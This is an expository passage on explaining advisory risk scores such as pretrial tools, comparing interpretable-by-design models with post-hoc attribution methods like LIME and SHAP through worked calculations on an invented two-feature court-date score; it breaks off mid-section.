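# Explaining simple predictive models used as advisers: post-hoc feature attribution and models interpretable by design

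## Advisory risk scores and the two ways to explain them

A risk score is an estimate of how likely an event is, calculated from recorded facts using a formula. The event might be a defendant missing a court date, the police rearresting a former prisoner, or fighting breaking out in a country within the year. Courts, prison services and foreign ministries use such scores as advice. A person considers the score along with whatever else is on file, then decides. If that person cannot find out why the score is high, it is hard for them to know when to disagree with it, and even harder for a defendant to contest it.

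Builders can explain a model's score in two broad ways. They can leave the model as it is and run a separate procedure to calculate how much each fact contributed to the score, or they can make the model short and simple enough that its rule serves as the explanation.

### From a table of cases to a piece of advice

An advisory risk score is built from a table in which each row is a past case, each column holds one recorded fact (a feature), and a last column records the outcome. *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2017) uses such a table from a large urban prosecutor's office in the United States. It held 165,000 cases of adults facing charges for nonviolent offences between 2010 and 2015, with 64 features, 49 about the charges and 15 about the defendant, such as age and earlier arrests. About 13% of the defendants later missed a court date. A fitting procedure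 searches for the formula that best predicts the outcome from the features, and the formula then turns a new case's features into a probability of that outcome.

The table lacks outcomes for some people, so the formula is based on incomplete data. Jung and colleagues fitted their models only to people whom a judge had released without bail, because what happens after such a release can be observed only for them. How the others would have behaved has to be estimated.

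An advisory tool is a model whose output informs a person who makes the final decision. One example is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), an American pretrial tool that uses nine factors to score three risks: missing court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. A local table then turns the scores into a recommendation. In the court that *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) examines, the judge receives advice on whether to require a signature or cash bail, and on what monitoring to impose. Chohlas-Wood, in a report for the Brookings Institution, notes that judges can disregard such recommendations if they seem too strict or too lax, and APPR's *How the PSA Works*, guidance for the courts that use the tool, states that the tool "does not replace judicial discretion". These sources describe the judge's formal power, but only observation can show how heavily judges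 rely on the advice in practice.

Courts and ministries now also test assistants built on language models. CalMatters reported in 2026 on trials in Los Angeles and Riverside of a tool that drafts orders and research memos for judges. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) describes similar exploration in diplomatic and military work. Feature attribution over a table of inputs does not describe how these systems work. Users cannot rely on the assistant's explanations of itself either, because *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that such explanations tend to be more convincing than accurate about what the model did.

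### How far a person can follow each kind of model

A points score is the easiest model to follow. Jung and colleagues made one with two features, age and earlier missed court dates. A defendant aged 21 to 25 gets 6 points for age, and one earlier missed court date adds 6 more. If the court releases everyone who scores below 10.5 and sets bail for the rest, it would set bail for this defendant, who has 12 points. Anyone in the courtroom can check the sum.

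Logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes/no outcomes, is a little harder to interpret. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a total z, and converts z into a probability with the curve p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The weights are visible, but a weight's effect on the probability depends on the case's other features. Increasing a feature with weight 1 by one unit raises p from 0.50 to 0.73 if z was 0, but only from 0.95 to 0.98 if z was 3.

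A decision tree is a series of questions ("under 25?", "any earlier missed date?") that ends in a predicted risk, and a small one fits on an index card. A random forest grows many trees, each on a random sample of the cases, and averages their predictions. Jung and colleagues built a random forest of 1,000 trees as a benchmark for their points score. A boosted model also combines many small trees, but it builds them in sequence, fits each one to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. A person can read any single tree in these models, but nobody can keep in mind how all the trees together produce the prediction.

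It would be wrong, though, to sort models by family name alone. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separated three things that people mean when they call a model transparent:

- Simulatability: a person can take the inputs and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time.
- Decomposability: each part of the model, such as one weight or one branch, has a plain meaning.
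- Algorithmic transparency: the training procedure is well understood, so that one can prove, for instance, that it always arrives at the same solution.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses these categories to sort models for tabular data, and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

Lipton concludes that a linear model with enough features, or a tree with enough depth, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A weight can also mislead, even when its meaning seems plain, if the reader doesn't know which other features the model includes. In Lipton's example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

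A large model can still be readable. The textbook chapter *Methods Overview* points out that boosted trees limited to one split each add up to something close to an additive model, which is a sum of separate terms, one per feature. A person can plot and read those terms one at a time, however many trees went into them.

### Too complicated, or merely withheld

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes two reasons for calling a model a black box. Its function may be too complicated for anyone to understand, or it may be proprietary. *How the machine thinks*, an article on opacity in algorithms that rank and classify people, adds the case where the formula is available but the reader lacks the training to understand it.

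The points behind the PSA are public. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) lists the nine factors and the outcomes each one helps predict. One missed court date in the past two years adds 2 points to the score for missing court, and an older one adds 1. The R Street Institute (2023) compares the PSA with COMPAS, a commercial score for reoffending, but can name only broad categories of COMPAS's factors, such as criminal history, family and employment, because the company does not disclose the specifics. Going by the tool's documentation, Rudin judges that COMPAS would be an interpretable model if its owner published it, which would mean that people can't see how it scores them because it is secret, not because it is too complex.

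Secrecy and complexity need different remedies. Publishing a model ends the secrecy but does not reduce the complexity, and a full printout of 1,000 trees is useless to a reader. Post-hoc methods, which explain a model from outside, address complexity but help less with secrecy. Most of them require running the model many times on altered inputs, so the vendor can use them but a defence lawyer who has only one printed score cannot.

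### Explaining afterwards, or building to be read

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate procedure produces after training. The most common kind for tabular models is feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to a prediction. The best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, both work this way. Another kind, the counterfactual explanation, describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the output.

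A model is interpretable by design when its own rule is short and plain enough for its users to follow. The builder achieves this by restricting the search beforehand, for example to trees with few branches or to whole-number points. Rudin holds that no all-purpose definition is possible, because what counts as readable depends on the field. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) includes an appendix of competing definitions. What counts as readable also depends on the user, since a judge may not be able to follow a logistic regression that a statistician reads at a glance.

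The two approaches also overlap. *Methods Overview* gives the example of logistic regression, where expressing the weights as odds or changes in probability requires further calculation after the model is built, which is already a little post-hoc explanation.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn that the claim that a model is inherently interpretable needs checking like any other. Their example is attention weights, a component of neural networks for language that researchers had treated as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on this. The claim is quick to check for a points score, because a person can add up the points by hand and see whether the total matches the one on the court's screen.

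### An invented score in two versions

Suppose a court uses a score for missing a court date that has just two yes/no features. Let x1 be 1 if the defendant has missed a date before and 0 if not, and let x2 be 1 if the defendant has another charge pending and 0 if not. Both facts are among the PSA's nine factors. In the invented court each is true of half the cases, and they are independent, so that knowing one tells you nothing about the other. (Real court records are rarely so obliging.) The score is a probability, and it comes in two versions:

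Version A: 0.10 + 0.20·x1 + 0.10·x2

Version B: 0.10 + 0.30·x1·x2

| Missed a date before (x1) | Pending charge (x2) | Version A | Version B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no | no | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| yes | no | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| no | yes | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| yes | yes | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average over all cases | | 0.25 | 0.175 |

Version A is additive. Version B contains an interaction, so the effect of one feature depends on the value of the other. For example, a pending charge adds nothing unless the defendant has also missed a court date. A defendant with both gets 0.40 under either version, so the judge can't tell from the score alone which formula produced it. Both versions are useful test cases because they are so easy to read that anyone can check an explanation against the formula.

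### Faithful to what?

The judge might receive this explanation with a risk score of 0.40: "The missed date and the pending charge each raised the risk on their own." This plausible explanation is true of Version A but false of Version B, where neither fact affects the score on its own.

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, whether or not it is faithful or the model was right. They also consider the setting discussed here, in which a judge receives a prediction of reoffending with an explanation attached, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. The judge then acts on a false belief about the model and has no reason to doubt it.

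Asking judges whether an explanation seems right therefore cannot show that it is faithful, and neither can finding that they make better decisions with it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make fewer mistakes, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

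Rudin goes further and argues that post-hoc explanations must be wrong, because an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Any other explanation misstates the model somewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg accept much of this. They write that an explanation is an approximation and loses information, and conclude that researchers should ask how faithful a method is, and for which cases, instead of expecting a yes or no. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still treats faithfulness as a matter of degree.

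Rudin's argument is strong against a surrogate model, a simpler model fitted to imitate another's outputs, if people treat it as a stand-in for the original. It is weaker against an explanation that answers one narrow question. For the defendant with both marks, "Without the pending charge the score would have been 0.10" is exactly true of Version B, even though it leaves out most of the formula.

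In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) treat an explanation as a statistic that summarises a function, much as an average summarises a population. A summary is useful only when it is clear which question it answers. Counterfactual explanations meet this standard because they answer "what would need to change to get a different prediction?". They argue that feature attributions mostly do not, because the methods are all meant to find the important features but return different lists, so they cannot all be measuring the same thing.

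Whether a surrogate model is a good explanation depends on the question it is meant to answer. In an example of Rudin's, a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history but not race. Both features are correlated with race in her data, so a surrogate that uses race could copy the model's outputs quite well. The surrogate would be wrong about which inputs the formula uses, but it may be a good account of how the scores differ between groups. Rudin would call it a summary of predictions rather than an explanation.

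The two versions of the court-date score show the same dependence in numbers. For the defendant with both marks, removing the pending charge lowers the score to 0.30 in Version A and 0.10 in Version B. The defendant's original score differs from the average by 0.15 in Version A and 0.225 in Version B. All four figures are faithful to the model, but the two pairs answer different questions. They describe only the model, so it does not follow from Version B that dropping a charge would make anyone more likely to appear in court.

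The question "How much did each feature contribute?" is harder to answer than either of these. In Version A, the formula keeps the two features in separate terms. In Version B, the extra 0.30 appears only when both features are present, and the formula does not specify how to divide it between them. A method that reports one number per feature therefore needs a rule from outside the formula for dividing it.

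## How LIME and SHAP calculate a feature's contribution

LIME fits a small linear model to the original model's outputs around one case and reports the linear model's weights. SHAP takes the difference between the prediction for that case and the average prediction, and divides it among the features using a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Both are forms of what *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) calls local feature attribution, meaning that they explain one prediction rather than the whole model. The two methods can give quite different numbers for the same defendant, even for a formula as small as Version B.

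### LIME: a linear model fitted around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the procedure needs only the model's outputs, so it runs on a forest of 1,000 trees as readily as on a points score. To explain one defendant's score, the program works through these steps:

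1. Perturb the case: make several thousand artificial defendants by changing features of the real one at random.
2. Query the model: run every artificial defendant through it and record the scores.
3. Weight by closeness: give each artificial defendant a weight that is larger the more closely he or she resembles the real one.
4. Fit a sparse linear model: find the weighted sum of a few features that best reproduces the recorded scores, with close resemblances counting most.
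5. Read the coefficients: report each feature's weight in that sum as its contribution.

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate LIME's output with a model that predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare that list with what she knows about flu.

Written as a formula, the explanation of case x is the model g that minimises

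L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model and g is a candidate explanation, in practice a linear model. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The loss L measures how badly g imitates f near x. It is a sum over the artificial cases z:

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The weight π_x(z) measures how close z is to x, and z′ is a simplified version of z written as zeros and ones. In the original paper, the penalty is a hard limit of K features per explanation. Trying every set of K features would take too long, so the program picks them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero, and then refits the model on those features by ordinary least squares. Ribeiro and colleagues report that this takes under three seconds on a laptop for a random forest of 1,000 trees and 5,000 artificial cases.

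*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the software builds the simplified version z′ by default from a table of numbers. It cuts each continuous feature into four bins that hold equal numbers of training cases. To make an artificial defendant, it picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value from within that bin. In z′, each feature becomes 1 if the artificial defendant falls into the same bin as the real one and 0 if not. A coefficient therefore applies to a range, such as "age between 21 and 25", and measures how the scores of people in that range differ from the scores of people outside it. Two defendants who fall into the same bins on every feature get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model scores them differently. For a categorical feature, according to the LIME package's documentation, the program draws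 values with the frequencies found in the training data and codes 1 when the value matches the real defendant's.

The default software also fits the line differently from the method in the paper. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) notes that the software uses ridge regression, which shrinks all the coefficients somewhat towards zero.

### The kernel width decides how local "local" is

Ribeiro and colleagues calculate the closeness weight as

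π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is the distance between the artificial case and the real one and σ is the kernel width. With a small σ, the weight drops off quickly, and only near-copies of the defendant influence the fit. With a large σ, distant cases count almost as much as near ones, and the coefficients approach those of a single linear model for everybody. Garreau and von Luxburg call the width the main free parameter of the method. Nothing in the original model determines its value, so somebody has to pick one.

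Most users keep LIME's default width, which the source code sets to 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. The default software calculates distance from only the zeros and ones, so D² is the number of features on which an artificial defendant differs from the real one. Garreau and von Luxburg give the software's weight with an extra factor of 2, as exp(−D²/2σ²). An artificial defendant who differs from the real one on every feature therefore has a weight of exp(−0.89), or about 0.41, however many features there are. The default neighbourhood is wide, since even an exact copy has a weight of only 1.

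The court-date score from the previous section shows how this affects an explanation. Version B is 0.10 + 0.30·x1·x2, where x1 marks an earlier missed date and x2 marks a pending charge. The defendant has both. There are only four kinds of defendant, so a person can do the whole fit by hand without sampling.

Give all four kinds the same weight. Defendants with a missed date score 0.40 or 0.10, depending on the pending charge, which averages 0.25. Defendants without one always score 0.10. LIME's coefficient for the missed date is the difference:

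(0.40 + 0.10)/2 − (0.10 + 0.10)/2 = 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15

The regression coefficient equals the difference of averages here because pending charges are equally common in both groups. In general, the two can differ. The same calculation gives 0.15 for the pending charge.

If the weight instead halves with each changed feature, the defendant's own type has weight 1, the two types with a single mark have weight 1/2 each, and the type with neither has weight 1/4. The average with a missed date becomes (1 × 0.40 + 1/2 × 0.10)/1.5 = 0.30. The average without one is still 0.10, so the coefficient rises to 0.20. With the software's default width, each changed feature multiplies the weight by about 0.64, and the coefficient is about 0.18 before the ridge penalty shrinks it. As the width approaches zero, only the smallest changes count and the coefficient approaches 0.30.

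All these numbers come from the same formula and the same defendant. A missed date raises the score by 0.30 for someone with a pending charge and doesn't change it for someone without one. LIME's coefficient is a weighted average of those two effects, and the kernel width determines the weights. Version A, 0.10 + 0.20·x1 + 0.10·x2, is already linear, so LIME's fit recovers 0.20 and 0.10 at any kernel width.

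Ribeiro and colleagues write that if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the artificial cases and showing that figure to the user. The figure would be a useful warning here. With equal weights, the fitted line for Version B is 0.025 + 0.15·x1 + 0.15·x2, which predicts 0.325 for a defendant whose actual score is 0.40. It is off by the same 0.075 for the other three kinds of defendant.

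### SHAP: sharing out the gap from the average

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a group's winnings among members who contribute unequally. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to predictive models and called their framework SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). SHAP treats the features as the group's members and the difference between a prediction and the average prediction as the winnings.

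Shapley's rule requires the winnings of every possible subgroup of players, so SHAP requires a prediction for every possible subset of known features. The value function, written v(S) for a set S of known features, supplies these predictions. Most trained models cannot produce them directly because they cannot run with blanks in the input. One older approach, which Lundberg and Lee describe, retrains the model from scratch for each subset of features, but the resulting numbers then describe many models, most of which the court never uses. Lundberg and Lee instead keep the one model and average over the unknown features, so v(S) is the expected prediction given the known features. It equals the average prediction over all cases when no features are known, and the defendant's own score when all of them are.

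The share of feature i, written φ_i, is then

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where M is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in the expected prediction when feature i becomes known on top of S. The factorials look forbidding but have a simple meaning. Imagine revealing the defendant's features one at a time, in a random order, and noting how far the expected score moves when feature i turns up. The formula gives the average of that movement over all possible orders.

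With two features there are only two orders. For Version B, with the two facts independent and each true of half the cases, the value function has four entries:

- nothing known: 0.175, the average score
- missed date known: 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.25
- pending charge known: 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.25
- both known: 0.40

If the missed date comes first, it raises the expected score from 0.175 to 0.25, a change of 0.075. If it comes last, it raises the score from 0.25 to 0.40, a change of 0.15. The average change is 0.1125, and the pending charge has the same average by symmetry. The explanation is therefore 0.175 + 0.1125 + 0.1125 = 0.40.

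In Version A, the order makes no difference. The average prediction is 0.25. Learning of the missed date adds 0.10 whether it comes first (0.25 to 0.35) or last (0.30 to 0.40), and learning of the pending charge adds 0.05 either way. These shares are half the formula's weights of 0.20 and 0.10 because SHAP compares the defendant with the average case, which has half a missed date and half a pending charge. Lundberg and Lee show that in linear models with independent features, a feature's share is its weight times the difference between its value and its mean. Their paper gives the formula's constant, here 0.10, as the starting value, but the starting value and the shares add up to 0.40 only if the starting value is the average prediction, 0.25.

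### What the axioms prove

Lundberg and Lee defend the rule by listing properties that an attribution ought to have and proving that only one rule has them all. They look at additive attributions, meaning a starting value plus one number per feature, and ask for three properties:

- Local accuracy: the starting value and the shares add up to the model's actual output for the case.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the case gets a share of zero.
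- Consistency: if someone changes the model so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever else is known, its share does not go down.

The same formula can be reached from a slightly different list of properties. *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024), a paper on software for such calculations, gives the game-theory version: the shares add up to the total, players who contribute equally get equal shares, a player who never changes anything gets zero, and when two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two games.

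*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) shows what can happen when an attribution method lacks consistency. Its first model is a tree that gives a sickness score of 80 to a patient with both fever and cough and 0 to everyone else, the same shape as Version B. The average score is 20. An earlier method for trees, the Saabas method, follows the patient down the branches and credits each split with the change in the average. This tree splits on fever first, so fever gets 20 (from 20 to 40) and cough gets 40 (from 40 to 80). The second model is identical except that a cough adds 10 points. Cough now matters more, so the fitting procedure splits on it first, but its credit under the Saabas method drops from 40 to 25, while fever's rises from 20 to 40. Cough's Shapley share rises, as it should, from 30 to 35, and fever's stays at 30. The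 Saabas method uses only the order in which the tree splits on the features, while the Shapley value averages over all possible orders.

Lundberg and colleagues also showed the first tree to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60-point rise between fever and cough. The most common answer was an equal split, which supports SHAP as a plausible rule. This result cannot show that the equal split is faithful, because the tree itself does not divide the 60 points between the two symptoms.

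The uniqueness proof is sound, but it covers less than people sometimes assume. Lundberg and Lee state it for a given mapping from "known" and "unknown" features to actual model inputs, which fixes the value function v. Once v is fixed, only one division of it satisfies the axioms. The proof does not determine which v to use, and two analysts who choose different ones will get different shares that both satisfy every axiom.

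LIME fails the test of local accuracy, since it gives 0.325 for a score of 0.40. Lundberg and Lee consider this a flaw, but whether it matters depends on how the numbers will be used. Someone who wants to know how steeply the score changes near this defendant doesn't particularly need the slopes to add up to the score.

### What to put in place of an absent feature

Suppose S contains only the missed date, and the value function needs an expected score with the pending charge unknown. There are two main ways to fill the gap. The interventional value function draws the absent features from their overall distribution, without regard to what is already known:

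v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

The conditional value function draws them from cases that share the known features:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

In the invented court, the two facts are independent, so both rules give the same answers. Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the implicit choices in attribution methods, that the rules agree only when the features are independent. Suppose instead that 80% of defendants with a missed date also have a pending charge, while each fact is still true of half of all defendants. For Version B with only the missed date known, the interventional value is still 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.25, but the conditional value is 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.34.

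The first figure is the average output if a clerk entered "yes" in the missed-date field of every defendant's record and changed nothing else. The second is the best guess of someone who knows this defendant missed a date but hasn't seen the rest of the file.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but, because it is hard to calculate, approximated it with the interventional one by assuming that features are independent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the interventional version is the right definition. However defendants' actual characteristics affect one another, only the values entered into the program cause its output. To find the effect of one value, one should therefore set it without adjusting the others to match, which is the interventional rule. The conditional rule also uses what one feature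 indicates about the others, so it can give a share to a feature that the formula never uses.

Some people don't regard it as a fault to assign a contribution to a feature the model doesn't use. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites the view that a feature has influence if its information reaches the output by any route, including through other features. An auditor might want race to receive a contribution to see how closely scores track race in a model that does not take race as an input.

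According to the same paper, both rules have drawbacks. The conditional rule needs another model of how the features are related, which someone has to build and which may be wrong. The interventional rule mixes one person's features with another's, so it gives the model combinations that never occur, such as a 19-year-old with convictions going back twenty years. The model will return a score for such a person, but nothing in its training data ensures that the score is sensible.

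### KernelSHAP: estimating the shares by regression

The Shapley formula uses every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each feature added. The PSA's nine factors give 512 subsets. Muschalik and colleagues, who store exact results for use as benchmarks, need 65,536 calls to the value function for 16 features. The prosecutor's table that Jung and colleagues used has 64 features, which would require more than 18 quintillion calls. Each call averages the model's output over many runs.

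Lundberg and Lee found a way around this that connects SHAP to LIME. The Shapley values turn out to be the solution of a weighted linear regression just like LIME's, in which each data point is a subset of known features and the target is v(S). LIME's penalty Ω has to go, and the closeness weight has to give way to

π(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) · |S| · (M − |S|) ]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. The procedure that uses these weights is KernelSHAP. Instead of running through all the subsets, it takes a sample of them and fits the regression to that, so its output for a model with many features is an estimate. In tests on two decision trees, one that used all of its 10 features and one that used 3 out of 100, Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needed fewer runs of the model than earlier sampling methods to reach a similar accuracy.

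LIME gives a case steadily less weight the more it differs from the defendant's. KernelSHAP instead gives the most weight to subsets in which very few or nearly all of the features are known, because those subsets are the most informative about what a feature contributes by itself. With ten features, a subset with one or nine known features has a weight of 0.10, while a subset with five has a weight of about 0.0014.

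The formula divides by zero for the empty set and the full set, so their weights are infinite. This forces the fitted line to pass exactly through the average prediction and the defendant's score, so the shares add up to the difference between them. In Version B, the line must start at 0.175 and the two shares must sum to 0.225. The other two data points, each with one feature known, both have the value 0.25, so fitting them exactly would require shares of 0.075 each. Those shares would fall 0.075 short of the required sum. Least squares splits the shortfall evenly, making each share 0.1125, which matches the earlier result.

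### TreeSHAP: exact values for trees

For models made of decision trees, Lundberg and colleagues developed a shortcut called Tree SHAP. It calculates exact values without sampling subsets of features.

It starts from a simple way to run a tree with missing information, working down from the top. At a branch that tests a known feature, it follows the defendant's answer. At a branch that tests an unknown feature, it follows both paths and averages the results, weighted by how many training cases went each way. Version B drawn as a tree tests for the missed date first and, only if there was one, for the pending charge. With nothing known, half the weight ends at 0.10 after the first test. The other half splits equally between 0.10 and 0.40, so the weighted average is 0.175, the same as before.

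Doing this separately for every subset would take as long as the original formula. Tree SHAP sends all the subsets down the tree together and records, at each branch, the proportion of subsets of each size that would follow it. It tracks size because a subset's Shapley weight depends on it. For T trees with at most L leaves each, M features and a depth of D, this reduces the computation from the order of T·L·2^M to the order of T·L·D². For a boosted model, a feature's contribution is the sum of its contributions in the separate trees. Lundberg and colleagues report that explaining one prediction from a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds. At that speed an analyst can explain every case in a dataset, and *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) combines these individual explanations to show how the whole model behaves.

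"Exact" here means exact for a particular value function. Averaging by training counts matches the conditional rule only in part. In the court where the two facts go together 80% of the time, if only the missed date is known, the method follows the tree to the second question and weights the branches there by the cases that reached it, which gives the conditional answer, 0.34. If only the pending charge is known, the method weights the branches at the top by the overall proportions, which gives the interventional answer, 0.25. A tree with the questions in the opposite order would swap the two numbers, although it would give every defendant the same score as this one does.

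According to its current documentation, the SHAP package offers both this approach, called "tree_path_dependent", and an interventional one, for which the documentation cites Janzing and colleagues. Since version 0.47, the package uses the interventional approach by default if the user supplies a set of background cases, and the one based on training counts otherwise. If a report says only "we calculated SHAP values", readers can't tell which approach its writers used, and the writers may not know either.

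Also by default, according to the documentation, the shares for a yes/no classifier built with XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, divide the log-odds rather than the probability. The log-odds are the total z that the logistic curve turns into a probability. If a boosted model reproduced Version B, each of the defendant's two marks would get a share of 0.67 by default, starting from an average of −1.75. Converted to a probability, that starting point is 0.148, not the average score of 0.175. A reader who took 0.67 for 67 percentage points would greatly overstate the mark's effect. The user can ask for shares of the probability instead, but only with the interventional option.

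### Integrated gradients

For models whose output changes smoothly with their inputs, mainly neural networks, there is a related method called integrated gradients. It moves in a straight line from a baseline case x′ to the real case x and adds up each feature's effect along the way:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i ] dα

Janzing and colleagues list the method's properties, including that the shares add up to f(x) − f(x′). If x1 and x2 in Version B could take any value between 0 and 1, and the baseline were a defendant with neither mark, each feature would get 0.15. The method is of little use for trees because their output stays constant between splits and then jumps.

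### Which question each number answers

For the defendant with both marks, the calculations so far give these results:

| Calculation | Version A: missed date, pending charge | Version B: missed date, pending charge | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP | 0.10, 0.05 | 0.1125, 0.1125 | How much of the gap between this score and the court's average falls to this mark, averaged over both orders of revealing the facts? |
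| LIME, equal weights | 0.20, 0.10 | 0.15, 0.15 | How much higher is the score with this mark than without it, on average over all four kinds of defendant? |
| LIME, weight halves with each change | 0.20, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.20 | How much higher is the score with this mark than without it, on average over defendants weighted towards this one? |
| Switch one feature off | 0.20, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.30 | How much lower would this defendant's score be without this mark? |

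All of these numbers are correct. In Version A, LIME and the switch agree, and SHAP differs only because it measures from the average case. In Version B, all four rows differ because the formula has an interaction, which each calculation handles differently. The switch gives the whole 0.30 to each feature, so its two numbers add up to 0.60, which is more than the score. Each number correctly measures the effect of changing one feature at a time, but the two can't be read as shares of the score.

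Suppose a defence lawyer shows that the pending charge belongs to someone else with the same name. Under Version B, the score drops from 0.40 to 0.10, but a SHAP chart that gives the charge 0.1125 would lead the lawyer to expect a drop of only that size. The SHAP figures are more useful to a court administrator who wants to know why this defendant's score differs from that of the usual caseload, because they add up to that difference.

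SHAP's attributions also depend on the other defendants in the court. Suppose the same defendant is scored with the same formula, Version B, in a court where half the defendants have missed a date but only one in ten has a pending charge, again independently. The average score is now 0.115. The expected score is 0.13 with only the missed date known and 0.25 with only the pending charge known. The missed date gets (0.015 + 0.15)/2 = 0.0825, and the pending charge gets (0.135 + 0.27)/2 = 0.2025. The defendant still scores 0.40, and the formula still treats the two marks alike. Janzing and colleagues discuss a similar case and see no fault in it, because a value far from the average does more to explain why a prediction is far from the average. That seems right given what SHAP measures, but it would surprise a judge who thought the shares depended only on the formula. LIME's coefficients change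 too, because LIME samples categorical features at their frequencies in the training data.

A pair of shares also conceals whether the features work together. An additive formula that added 0.225 for each mark would give the same 0.1125 and 0.1125 in the original court as Version B does. Lundberg and colleagues therefore extended the method to report interactions between pairs of features. For two features, the interaction is what both together add beyond the sum of what each adds alone. In Version B, using the value function for the original court, it is

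0.40 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.175 = 0.075

The same sum for Version A is 0.40 − 0.35 − 0.30 + 0.25 = 0, so this number does distinguish the two formulas. It can still be misread, because after the 0.075 is taken out, each mark in Version B keeps a "main effect" of 0.075, even though neither mark does anything without the other. This main effect arises because learning that a defendant has one mark raises the chance that he has both from one in four to one in two.

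The software that Muschalik and colleagues describe also calculates contributions for groups of three or more features. They present this as a trade-off between completeness and simplicity, because reporting every group would reproduce the value function exactly but produce too many numbers for anyone to read. With the 64 features in the prosecutor's table, the pairs alone come to 2,016 numbers for a single defendant.

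## What mathematics shows about when attributions are faithful

SHAP's numbers are exactly right for models that add up a separate term for each feature. When features interact or depend on one another, the numbers are still correct by SHAP's own definition, but they can no longer be used to answer several other questions that a judge or a lawyer would naturally ask. Researchers have proved a good deal about where this happens, and most of it can be illustrated with a court score based on two yes/no facts.

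### Additive models

An additive model has the form

f(x) = c + g_1(x_1) + … + g_M(x_M)

where each g can be any curve. Risk might fall steeply until the age of 25 and then level off, as long as age has the same effect for everyone. The interventional value function fills in unknown features from their overall distribution, so the expected score with the features in S known is

v(S) = c + Σ_{k in S} g_k(x_k) + Σ_{k not in S} E[g_k(X_k)]

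When feature j becomes known, its actual term replaces its average term and nothing else moves. The change is the same whatever S contains, so averaging over all the orders leaves it as it is:

φ_j = g_j(x_j) − E[g_j(X_j)]

In a linear model with weights β_j, this is β_j(x_j − E[x_j]), the rule behind Version A's shares of 0.10 and 0.05.

Lundberg and Lee assumed independent features when they derived the linear case. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) prove that for interventional SHAP the result holds for any additive model, however strongly its features depend on one another. They also trained an additive model on a public travel dataset and ran KernelSHAP on it with default settings. The values for the feature they plotted fell almost exactly on the model's curve for that feature. An analyst who plots each defendant's attribution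 for age against the defendant's age would likewise see the model's age term, shifted by a constant.

SHAP recovers a model's terms exactly only on the scale where those terms add up. For logistic regression, it does so when it divides the log-odds among the features, but not when it divides the probability.

This result is of limited use to anyone who has access to an additive model, since they can plot its terms without SHAP. The attribution is more useful to an outsider who is allowed to run the model but not inspect it. Even then, the outsider has to know from another source that the model is additive, because the attributions for one defendant do not show it.

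### What interactions do to the shares

Any model can be written as a sum if the sum may include terms for pairs of features, for triples and so on:

f(x) = f_0 + Σ f_i + Σ f_ij + Σ f_ijk + …

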